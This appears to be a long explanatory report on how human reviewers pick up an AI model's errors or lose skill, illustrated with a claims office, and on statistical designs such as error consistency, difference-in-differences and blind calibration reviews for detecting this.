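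Participants also judged five new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule did not determine how to classify them. In the second experiment, participants who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.15 in the control group. In the third, the averages were 3.72 for those who had already used the AI and 2.65 for those who had not yet seen it. Participants seem to have extended the AI's mistake to similar cases. Similarly, a claims handler who had adopted a model's mistake about late police reports might also start refusing claims with late repair estimates.

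Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably keep people from taking on its errors. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had detected errors in its recommendations. An office can't assume that reviewers who complain about a model are unaffected by it.

These experiments provide the clearest evidence of error adoption, but their conditions were far from those of ordinary work. The participants were not clinicians, and the rule was new to them. Experienced professionals might be harder to influence, or they might see a model's mistake many more times than the participants did and make it out of habit. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can have long-term effects, but they tested participants immediately after switching off the AI, so it is unknown how long the errors would have lasted.

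### Learning from the AI's earlier answers

Reviewers can also adopt an error while they continue to use the AI. In the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people answered each case themselves before seeing the AI's answer. A growing bias in these first answers could not come from copying the AI's recommendation for that case, but people could have learned it from earlier cases.

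One experiment used pictures of 12 faces. Participants decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy, and exactly half the pictures were more sad. The experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people judged the pictures without help and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time on new pictures.
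3. A new group judged pictures alone and then with the classifier. In the second part, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could change their own.

When the new group worked alone, 49.9% of their first answers were "more sad". After they began seeing the classifier's answers, that share rose from 50.7% in the first block of pictures to 61.4% in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead, and their first answers showed no such rise.

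This difference arose partly because the classifier's answers were more biased than people's, and partly because participants responded differently to a source they believed was an AI. When the researchers labelled the classifier's answers as human, or human answers as coming from an AI, participants' bias still grew, but by less than with a correctly labelled AI.

The classifier exaggerated the original bias because the human answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it accurate answers with a three-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the bias almost exactly. When they gave it random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the training data contain little other information, the classifier's best guess is always the more common answer.

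A claims office could amplify a bias by training its next model on handlers' decisions. If handlers decide late-report claims inconsistently but refuse them slightly too often, the new model may recommend refusing them much too often, and handlers may then pick up the stronger bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a model trained on people's slightly biased answers became more biased, and other people who used it became more biased too. They didn't train another model on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the bias would grow over repeated updates.

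#### Accurate AI can improve unaided judgement

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, again answering before they saw the AI's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, and another overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average.

With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up where people used only this algorithm, and for longer, their bias increased by 5.0 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of participants' errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A model update could therefore improve reviewers' judgment even when they work unaided, so reviewer drift after an update isn't always harmful.

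Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Asking reviewers how much a model affects their decisions is therefore likely to miss some of its harmful influence.

### Warnings about AI errors

If people adopt errors because they trust the AI too much, a warning might help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments with the same tissue-sample task. Participants first judged 60 samples with a biased AI and then 25 without it. The table shows how often they misjudged the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

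| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First: told that 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
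| Third: general warning, never saw the AI's advice | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment involved 175 students. Both accuracy messages carried the same information, but the one about errors seemed to work better. Error rates differed across the three groups, with a partial eta squared of 0.043. This is the share of variation in error rates that the grouping explains after setting aside other factors. By the usual convention, it falls between a small effect (0.01) and a medium one (0.06).

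The only statistically significant difference between individual groups was in the second half of the assisted phase, when people told about the 20% error rate made fewer errors than those told nothing. The groups didn't differ significantly after the AI assistance ended, so the first experiment provides little evidence that telling people about the error rate kept them from adopting the AI's errors.

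People who received no accuracy information also estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3% on average, which was closer to the true 16.7% than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed its wrong advice most often, so a reviewer can know roughly how often a model is wrong and still not know which recommendations to doubt.

In the second experiment, with 198 people, the warning said that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. Participants who read it made about half as many errors in both phases, with an overall effect size of 0.039.

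The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people, and the benefit of the warning was less clear. When the AI's advice was displayed, people who had read the warning made almost as many errors as those who had not. The overall effect size was 0.145, but this mainly reflects the large gap between people who saw the AI's advice and those who never did.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced error adoption, because after the AI stopped, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never seen its advice, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) didn't differ significantly, so this doesn't prove that the warning had an effect. A simple test of that difference using the published averages gives a p-value of roughly 0.05, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Together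 with the larger difference in the second experiment, this result suggests that a warning probably reduces adoption, but by an uncertain amount.

In the first two experiments, the warnings had no detectable effect on how people judged evenly split samples. In the third, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistake on these samples more than people who had not.

None of the warnings described the kind of sample on which the AI failed. An office that has compared its model versions case by case could give handlers a more specific warning, for example that the new version wrongly refuses theft claims. The experiments don't show whether such a warning would work better. The office would also have to revise it after every update, because an outdated warning could make handlers distrust correct recommendations. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people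 were less likely to trust a fair model after a warning about bias.

More extensive training isn't guaranteed to solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Loss of skill after using AI

Reviewers can also get worse at working without AI, even if they don't copy the model's errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility in Poland by comparing colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The AI marks possible adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

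Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

This could mean that doctors had become less skilled or less attentive when working alone. But the researchers didn't assign clinics at random to introduce AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so a change in patients' age or sex would affect the detection rate. So would a change in the reasons for the examinations or in how well patients had prepared. If doctors' workload had grown, they might also have searched less carefully. And once AI was available, the unassisted examinations included only patients whose doctors had not used it, and these patients may have differed from those in the earlier period.

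Sánchez therefore treats the fall as a single finding from a design open to confounding. The review also reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The two results are compatible, because an AI could help doctors while they use it and still leave them worse at working without it.

Researchers can't tell from the overall detection rate whether doctors have adopted a particular error from the AI. Suppose an AI often missed flat adenomas but found raised ones reliably. If doctors working alone began missing more flat adenomas but not more raised ones, they could plausibly have picked up the AI's error. If they missed more of both, a general loss of skill or attention would be more likely. To make this comparison, researchers would need a second examination or some other way to find the adenomas that doctors missed.

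The same distinction affects how a claims office should respond. A handler who has adopted one of the model's mistakes may need to relearn how to judge late-report claims, while one who has lost skill in general may need regular practice at deciding claims without the model.

### Experiments, workplaces and real model updates

Laboratory experiments can establish that an AI caused people's errors, because researchers control the advice and assign people to groups at random. The experiments don't show how common such errors are at work. A sixth of the recommendations were wrong in the longer tissue-sample experiments, as were more than half of the scored figures in the study by Beck and colleagues. Many deployed systems are wrong less often. Their reviewers would have fewer chances to pick up a system's mistakes, but might also become less watchful.

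Workplace evidence is sparser and points in different directions. The hotline study shows that professionals can recognise some wrong scores, and the colonoscopy study suggests that unaided performance may fall. The closest workplace evidence that reviewers adopt a model's errors is a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute cite. In it, clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Vicente and Matute report that Kwong and colleagues believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This would show that a model can change professional judgement, but adopting its criteria isn't necessarily an error.

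None of these studies follows the same reviewers before and after a real model update. Bansal and colleagues replaced one AI with another during a game, but participants couldn't judge the objects without the AI, so the experiment could not measure whether they took on its errors. The tissue-sample experiments removed the AI, whereas after a real update reviewers usually keep receiving recommendations, which may contradict what they learned from the old version.

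A handler who has learned to refuse late-report claims might therefore recover faster if a corrected model keeps recommending payment. Or she might override those correct recommendations because they now look wrong to her. In that case, her override rate on late-report claims would rise just after the model improved, and a manager could easily conclude that the update had made the model worse.

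## Measuring errors that reviewers share with the model

A claims office can count the claims that both its handlers and its model get wrong. A high count may mean that handlers have adopted the model's errors. But handlers who have never seen the model's recommendations may make many of the same mistakes.

### Why shared errors do not prove adoption

Some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by running several versions and taking the majority's output. The method assumes that versions written separately will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 independently written versions of a program, and found that it did not hold. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports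 a similar pattern for people and models grading French essays. Human raters gave the same grade 78% of the time on essays that all four models graded correctly, but only 63% on essays that all four got wrong.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a formula for this effect. They consider a reader and a computer tool that both look for signs of cancer in mammograms. Suppose the tool misses a cancer with average probability P_M and the reader with average probability P_H, and neither affects the other. Then:

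P(both miss) = P_M × P_H + cov(P_M, P_H)

The covariance is positive if the mammograms that are hard for the tool also tend to be hard for the reader. The tool and the reader will then share more misses than we would expect from the two averages alone, even if the reader never sees the tool's output.

Shared errors can also arise because models learn from past human decisions, as Glickman and Sharot's classifier did. Models can influence those decisions in turn. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the data that future models learn from. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that an update can amplify a model's errors. Colacci (2025) suggests in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining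 after deployment* leaving out outcomes that the deployed model may have affected. For a claims office, that could mean training only on decisions that handlers made without a recommendation.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a statistic called error consistency to test whether people and image classifiers make errors on the same pictures. It compares how often two decision-makers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is:

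expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The statistic, Cohen's kappa, is then:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewer and the model share no more errors than chance would produce, and a kappa of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases.

Suppose a handler judging claims blind is 95% accurate and the model is 94% accurate. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896. If the observed agreement is 0.92, kappa is 0.024 / 0.104, or about 0.23. In 1,000 claims, the handler makes 50 errors and the model makes 60. They share 15 of these errors, compared with 3 expected by chance.

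Differences in difficulty between claims could explain almost all of this overlap. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are hard. The handler gets 36 of the hard claims and 14 of the other 900 wrong, while the model gets 40 and 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will share about 14.4 errors on the hard claims (36 × 40 / 100) and 0.3 on the rest. The total of 14.7 is close to the observed 15, even though the handler adopted none of the model's errors in this example.

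Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two decision-makers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the remaining responses were independent. A kappa of 0.23 would correspond to copying about 23% of responses. Kappa describes the strength of the relationship but is not evidence that anyone copied, because cases that are hard for both can produce the same value.

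Kappa also depends on accuracy, so it is a poor measure to track across an update. If the new version made only 20 errors in 1,000 claims and the handler still made 50, kappa could not exceed about 0.56, even if the handler's errors included all 20 of the model's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%, so a fall in kappa after an update may mean only that the model has improved.

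The estimate is also noisy. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per decision-maker and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%. They calculate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw cases at random from the data, with replacement, recompute kappa each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. For the handler and model above, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.12 to 0.34 with 1,000 claims. With only 200 claims, the interval would include zero.

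No particular value of kappa indicates adoption. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Newer models err much more like people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the strongest vision models reached 0.54 to 0.59, compared with an average of 0.489 between people. The paper compared each model with the average of ten people, which may be easier to match than one person. Kappa between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. If it varies this much between people, an office can't tell from one handler's kappa whether the model has influenced her.

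### Estimating adoption from an update

An update introduces new model errors on a known date, so the office can measure handlers' judgement on the same kind of claim before and after they are exposed to those errors. It would proceed as follows:

1. Before the release, the office runs both versions on claims with agreed answers. It picks out the negative flips, which only the new version gets wrong, and a comparison group of claims that both versions get right.
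2. It divides each group at random into batches, so that no handler sees the same claim twice.
3. Handlers judge one batch blind before the update.
4. Three months after the update, they judge another batch blind. They also judge a third batch of negative flips with the new version's recommendation displayed.

Suppose the handlers' error rates are:

| Type of claim | Blind, before the update | Blind, three months later | With the recommendation, three months later |
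|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version is wrong | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| Both versions are right | 4% | 5% | not measured |

Showing the wrong recommendation raises the error rate from 19% to 50%, so deference accounts for 31 points. Blind errors on the same kind of claim rose by 9 points, from 10% to 19%. But they also rose by one point on claims that both versions get right, which suggests that handlers became slightly less accurate for some other reason. Subtracting that point leaves an adoption estimate of 8 points:

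adoption = (19 − 10) − (5 − 4) = 8

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. The initial 10% includes errors that handlers make because these claims are hard, as well as any old habits that the model learned from the handlers. Subtracting it removes both from the estimate.

The deference estimate requires handlers' judgments of comparable claims with and without advice, which ordinary records don't provide. In an invented example from Strigini and colleagues, readers miss 90% of difficult cancers when the tool also misses them, but only 40% when the tool finds them. The tool may be influencing the readers, or the cancers it misses may be harder to see. Separating these effects requires readings of the same mammograms with and without the tool. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed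 data of this kind from 50 professionals who had each read 180 mammograms both ways. They warn that common assessment methods can miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse.

Sampling error can easily hide an effect of 8 points. If each of the four blind rates came from 200 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 16 points.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

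The calculation assumes that, without the update, blind error rates would have risen by the same number of points on both types of claim. That may be wrong if one type is harder. The comparison rate rose from 4% to 5%, an increase of one point, or a quarter. If whatever caused that increase also raised errors on the harder claims by a quarter, their rate would have gone from 10% to 12.5% without any adoption, and the estimate would be 6.5 points. The office can avoid choosing between the two calculations by using comparison claims that handlers found equally hard before the update, with a blind error rate of about 10%.

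A change in staff could produce the whole result. Suppose experienced handlers are as accurate as before, with blind error rates of 10% on the negative flips and 4% on the comparison claims, while new recruits have rates of 28% and 6%. If recruits make up half the office after three months, the averages are 19% and 5%, as in the table, even though no handler has adopted the model's errors. The office should therefore compare the same handlers before and after, and check that those who left were not unusually accurate.

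Training handlers can bias the estimate in either direction. A course that warned them about the new version's errors could lower their blind error rate and hide some adoption. A memo urging them to be stricter about late reports could raise the rate even if they had never seen the new model. General pressure on handlers to refuse doubtful claims could also look like adoption. If most of the negative flips were valid claims that the new version wrongly refused, and the comparison group contained many invalid claims, stricter handlers would make more errors on the flips and fewer on the comparison claims. Using the same proportion of valid claims in both groups reduces this risk.

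If the office took its first batch of claims in spring and its second after a storm, the later claims might be harder. Dividing one pool of claims at random prevents this, provided that the correct answers haven't changed in the meantime. The office should choose claims by the models' errors and never by the handlers', because handlers would probably do better the next time, by chance alone, on claims they had just got wrong.

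Even if all these assumptions hold, the estimate measures the effect of the whole change in advice. The old version got claims like these right, so handlers saw correct recommendations before the update. Some of their later errors may come from losing that help rather than from learning the new version's mistake.

An office that releases the update in stages can make a stronger comparison. It could randomly choose half its handlers to start with the new version while the rest keep the old one, and give both groups the same blind claims. If errors on the negative flips rise only among handlers using the new version, a memo or course that reached everyone is unlikely to be the cause. But if handlers discuss claims across groups, errors could spread and make the update's effect look smaller than it is.

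### Errors that outlast the old version

The office can also run a mirror test to check whether handlers still make errors typical of the old version after the update. The test uses claims that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right.

Suppose the old version wrongly refused many late-report claims and the new one doesn't, but six months after the update, handlers judging blind still refuse 18% of these claims. The handlers may have adopted the error from the old version, as participants did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. But late-report claims may also be hard for people to judge, or the old version may have learned the error from handlers.

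Recruits who joined after the old version was retired provide a useful comparison:

| Handlers | Old version wrong, new version right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with the old version | 18% | 4% |
| Joined after it was retired | 9% | 6% |

The longer-serving handlers are better than the recruits at the comparison claims but much worse at the claims the old version got wrong. The difference between these two gaps is (18 − 9) − (4 − 6) = 11 points. Inexperience can't easily explain this, because it should make recruits worse at both. The old version's influence is a likely cause, though the recruits' training may have covered late reports better. Its effect could also be larger than 11 points if recruits have picked up the old version's mistakes from their colleagues.

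To find out whether the error predates the old version, people can recheck a sample of files from before the office used any model. If they find that handlers were already wrongly refusing 18% of late-report claims, the model probably didn't introduce the habit.

A fall in these errors after the update is harder to interpret. If the blind error rate dropped from 18% to 10% while the comparison rate stayed the same, handlers might be unlearning an error they had adopted, or they might be learning something they had never known from the new version's correct recommendations.

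### Human forecasts before and after ChatGPT

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of adoption outside the laboratory by comparing people's forecasting errors with those of language models before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the same events.

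For each of five topics, Spiro calculated the average bias, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). On technology questions, for example, the models overestimated the probability by 0.249 on average. If people were adopting the models' errors, their biases across the five topics should have become more like the models' after the launch.

Instead, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.87 for questions settled before the launch and −0.28 for those settled afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The high correlation before the launch fits this explanation, since people could not have learned these biases from ChatGPT. Testing today's models on only the earlier questions would have been misleading, because it would have shown a strong resemblance that had nothing to do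 with adoption.

The fall in the correlation is weak evidence that people resisted the models' influence, because the two periods contain different questions. About 200 were settled before the launch and 60 afterwards. Geopolitics made up nearly half of the earlier questions but about a third of the later ones, and the questions within each topic also changed. A few surprising events could change a topic's average bias even if people forecast as they had before. Chance could also easily have produced the change in correlation (permutation test, p = 0.92).

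Most of the reversal comes from technology, a small topic where the human bias went from +0.250 across 16 questions to −0.081 across eight. For the other four topics, the correlation fell from about 0.55 before the launch to about 0.41 afterwards, a much smaller change. Spiro suggests that technology-minded forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' overconfidence, but acknowledges that the change may be noise.

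In another test, Spiro avoided the problem of changing questions by using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. People's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' (r = 0.20). They also moved towards the eventual outcomes, which would happen anyway as more information became available. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant sign that the models had influenced people. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

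Neither test recorded who had used a language model. The models Spiro tested were also newer than those available to forecasters in early 2023. A claims office, by contrast, knows which model version each handler used and can have the same handlers judge the same kind of claim before and after an update.

### Weaker signals from everyday records

Blind judgements take time, so an office may want to use figures it already records. These can help it decide where to look for adoption, but they can't establish that adoption has occurred.

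#### Override rates for each type of error

Suppose handlers override 60% of the model's wrongful refusals of late-report claims in the first month after an update and 35% in the sixth, while their override rate for its other errors stays at 50%. The problem is probably specific to late reports, since a general loss of vigilance should lower both rates. But the override rate doesn't show whether handlers are deferring to the displayed recommendation or have come to agree with it. The override log alone also doesn't show which recommendations were wrong.

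Override rates can also change because the model has adapted to the reviewer. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) studied people who labelled tweets with the help of suggested labels. They often corrected the suggestions for certain types of tweet, which the paper takes as a sign that they remained critical. It warns that this may not hold when a model keeps learning from each person's labels, because the person and the model can reinforce each other's biases. However, more adaptation didn't always raise acceptance. It led one person to accept fewer suggestions, and the person who accepted the most in the second round had seen their suggestions change less.

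In a review of research on automation bias, Alberdi (2009) cautions that apparent over-reliance can have several causes and that training doesn't address all of them. A falling override rate is therefore a reason to run a blind check before sending handlers on a training course.

#### Review time

Handlers who spend less time on each claim may be checking less carefully, they may have become more skilled, or the new version may be giving them recommendations that are easier to check, as may have happened in Mohanty and colleagues' photo-search experiment.

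Comparing review times on similar claims is more informative than tracking the overall average. If handlers used to spend two minutes longer on wrong recommendations than on correct ones, they were probably noticing that something didn't fit. If that difference disappears for late-report claims but not for others, the office should have handlers judge some late-report claims without seeing the recommendation. Times alone can't show whether handlers have adopted the error, because someone who defers without reading the file may be just as quick as someone who sincerely agrees.

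#### Similarity between reviewers

If many handlers learn the same mistake from one model, their decisions may become more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Across different papers, these reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for reviews that people had written or helped to write.

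The difference is small, and Baumann and colleagues measured similarity of wording and content, not shared errors. Their result applies to reviews written by an AI, whereas adoption concerns what people decide without the AI. In a claims office, handlers' written reasons could become more alike because they all paste in the model's explanation, even if their own judgement hasn't changed.

Agreement between handlers can also increase for good reasons, such as clearer rules or better training, so the office should check whether they agree more often on wrong answers. Suppose two handlers judge 100 negative flips blind before the update and share 2 errors. After the update, they judge a similar set blind and share 9, while their shared errors on comparison claims stay the same. This would be better evidence that they had adopted the model's errors than a general rise in agreement, although a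 misleading memo they both read could also have caused it.

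## Independently sampled calibration reviews

A claims office needs correct answers to a fair sample of its own claims to tell whether the model has improved or review has weakened, and whether reviewers accept recommendations on their merits or simply defer to them. Live decisions and appeals cannot supply those answers, so the office has to draw closed claims at random and have other people decide them again without seeing the model's recommendations.

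"Independently sampled calibration review" isn't a standard term, so an office that orders one from an auditor should spell out the procedure it wants. "Calibration" here has its everyday sense, as in checking a scale against a known weight. The word can mislead because statisticians use it for forecasts whose probabilities match how often events happen.

### Three kinds of independence

The selection of claims to recheck must not depend on the AI's flags or the reviewer's choice. If the office rechecks only claims where the reviewer overrode the AI or the model's confidence was low, it will find errors but won't learn how common they are across all claims.

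The judges must be people other than the original reviewer, who may remember the claim and has a decision to defend.

Judges must work blind, seeing neither the recommendation nor the live decision. Otherwise they may defer to the model as the handler did, and the review will record the shared mistake as correct.

Many ordinary checks meet only part of this standard. An appeals team has new reviewers judge each case, but claimants choose which cases to appeal. A monthly audit of randomly chosen cases avoids that problem, but if the auditor can see the AI's recommendation, the audit reveals little about how much reviewers defer to it.

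### One review cycle

1. Sampling frame: the office lists every claim decided in the period, including those the system closed automatically and those on which the model gave no usable answer. It checks the total against a separate record, such as payments and refusal letters, because a claim missing from the list can't enter the sample.
2. Random draw: someone outside the claims team draws the sample by computer after the decisions are final, so handlers can't take extra care over the chosen claims. A lost file stays in the sample as missing, and nobody replaces it with another.
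3. Two blind judgements: an assistant prepares each file as it stood on the day of the decision and removes anything that reveals the recommendation or the outcome. Two judges then decide the claim separately, under the policy wording in force at the time.
4. Adjudication: if the judges differ, a senior person reads the file and both sets of reasons, still blind, and settles the answer. Where the policy allows either decision, the adjudicator records that instead of forcing a choice.
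5. Comparison: only now does the office attach the recommendation and the live decision to each file and count how often each was wrong.
6. Report: the office publishes the error rates with their margins of uncertainty, along with the number of missing files, disagreements between judges and claims with no single correct answer.

A sample of 811 claims might produce these counts:

| | Live decision right | Live decision wrong | Total |
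|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 739 | 7 | 746 |
| Recommendation wrong | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| Total | 771 | 40 | 811 |

The table gives the three rates that an override log leaves unknown. The model is wrong on 8.0% of claims (65/811), handlers catch 49% of its errors (32/65), and they wrongly overturn 0.9% of its correct recommendations (7/746).

Missing files can matter as much as sampling error. If 20 of the 811 files were lost and 40 of the other 791 decisions were wrong, the error rate in the full sample could be from 4.9% to 7.4%. Files may be missing because something went wrong with the claim, so the office shouldn't assume they resemble the rest.

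A second judge is worth the expense because a single judge's mistakes usually make the live decisions look worse than they are. Suppose 5% of live decisions are wrong and a single judge gets 2% of claims wrong at random. The measured error rate would be 6.8% (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02), because most of the judge's mistakes fall on claims that the handler got right.

If two such judges made unrelated errors, about 32 of the 811 claims would go to adjudication, and the judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. But if they shared half their errors, only about 16 claims would go to adjudication, and the judges would agree on a wrong answer for another eight. A low disagreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the review was good. The office should also send the adjudicator a random selection of agreed claims, without identifying them as such.

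### How many claims to judge

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the office needs about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, this gives 811 claims. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

Detecting a change takes more, because both periods contribute sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs this many claims in each period:

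n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Reliably detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 4% to 6% requires judging about 1,860 claims before the update and as many after it. An office that judged 811 in each period would miss such a rise more often than it detected it.

A change in how carefully handlers check is even harder to detect. In the opening example, overrides may have fallen because handlers went from catching half of the model's errors to catching 37.75%. Detecting that drop takes about 254 wrong recommendations in each period. If the model is wrong on 8% of claims, the office would have to judge nearly 3,200 random claims per period to find that many.

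Even if the judges find no errors in 300 claims, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a month.

### Sampling more of the disputed claims

After an update, the most informative claims are those on which the old and new versions disagree. These made up 8% of claims in the earlier flip table, so a random sample of 600 would contain only about 48 of them. The office can instead divide the month's claims into two groups (strata), one where the versions agree and one where they disagree, and draw a separate random sample from each.

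| Group | Share of all claims | Claims judged | Wrong live decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions disagree | 8% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Versions agree | 92% | 400 | 12 | 3% |

Simply adding the two samples gives 42 errors in 600 claims, or 7%. That figure is misleading, because a third of the sample comes from a group that makes up only 8% of the work. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of all claims:

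0.08 × 15% + 0.92 × 3% = 3.96%

The larger sample of disputed claims shrinks the margin of error for those claims from about 10 points to 5. The margin for the overall estimate is plus or minus 1.6 points, about the same as for a random sample of 600, so the overall estimate is no more precise.

Stratified sampling uses the AI's output to decide how many claims to draw from each group. The draw is still independent in that every claim has a known chance of selection, and the weights correct for the different sampling rates. The result becomes biased if the office leaves out a group or lets a manager pick the claims within one.

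The office can also use this design to estimate how much work it would take to look for error adoption. In the previous section's example, handlers' blind error rate on claims that only the new version gets wrong rose from 10% to 19%. Detecting that rise takes about 236 such claims in each period. The office can't identify these claims until someone has settled the correct answers, and only 30 of the 80 disagreements in the flip table were of this kind. To find 236, it would have to settle about 630 of a month's 800 disagreements in each period. The adoption estimate also subtracts any change on comparison claims, which requires further judgements. The handlers whose blind judgement the office is measuring can't also set the correct answers.

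### Using predictions to reduce the number of judgements

A language model can grade the decision on every claim, but its grades may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many model predictions, such as these grades, with a small set of human judgements to get valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. The method corrects the average prediction by the average error that people find in a random sample.

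*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. With L judged claims and U unjudged ones, it is:

estimate = (λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg)

The first sum covers the unjudged claims and the second covers the judged ones. g is 1 if the grader flags a live decision as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the judges' answer to the same question. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the judges' answers. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased.

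Suppose the office has 600 of its 10,000 claims judged at random, and the judges find 24 wrong decisions (4%). The grader flags 39 of the same 600 (6.5%), including 18 of the 24 real errors. It flags 7% of the 9,400 unjudged claims. With λ = 1, the estimate is:

7.0% + (4.0% − 6.5%) = 4.5%

The grader's tendency to flag too many decisions no longer affects the estimate. But the margin is 1.8 points, wider than the 1.6 points from the 600 judgements alone, because this grader makes more mistakes than there are errors to find.

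*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by choosing λ from the data. For an average, the best λ is the covariance of Z and g divided by (1 + L/U) times the variance of g. Here λ is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 4.2% with a margin of 1.3 points. Without the grader, the office would have needed human judgements on about 860 claims to get that margin, so the grader saved 260 judgements. If the grader's flags were unrelated to real errors, the best λ would be zero and the grader would save nothing. The sample has only 24 real errors, so the office can't estimate λ very precisely and should treat the saving as approximate.

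*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) assumes that the judged and unjudged cases come from the same distribution and that the predictor is independent of the judged cases. If engineers tuned the grader on the 600 judged claims, they would break the independence assumption, and the grader would look more accurate on those claims than on the rest. An office that samples disputed claims more heavily must calculate separately for disputed and undisputed claims.

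The method suits an office that monitors over time because each review has its own human correction. If the provider changes the grader between two reviews, the estimates stay unbiased as long as one grader version scores all the claims within each review. But the correction can't remove the judges' own mistakes.

### Rescoring old scripts in examinations

When an examination board reuses an essay question, a rise in marks could mean better essays or more lenient raters. To help tell which, the board can use trend scoring, in which current raters mark a selection of old answers again. Those answers haven't changed, so a general shift in their marks points to the raters. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) describes a version for a widely used English test, in which raters rescored random samples of old responses when the same test was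 given again.

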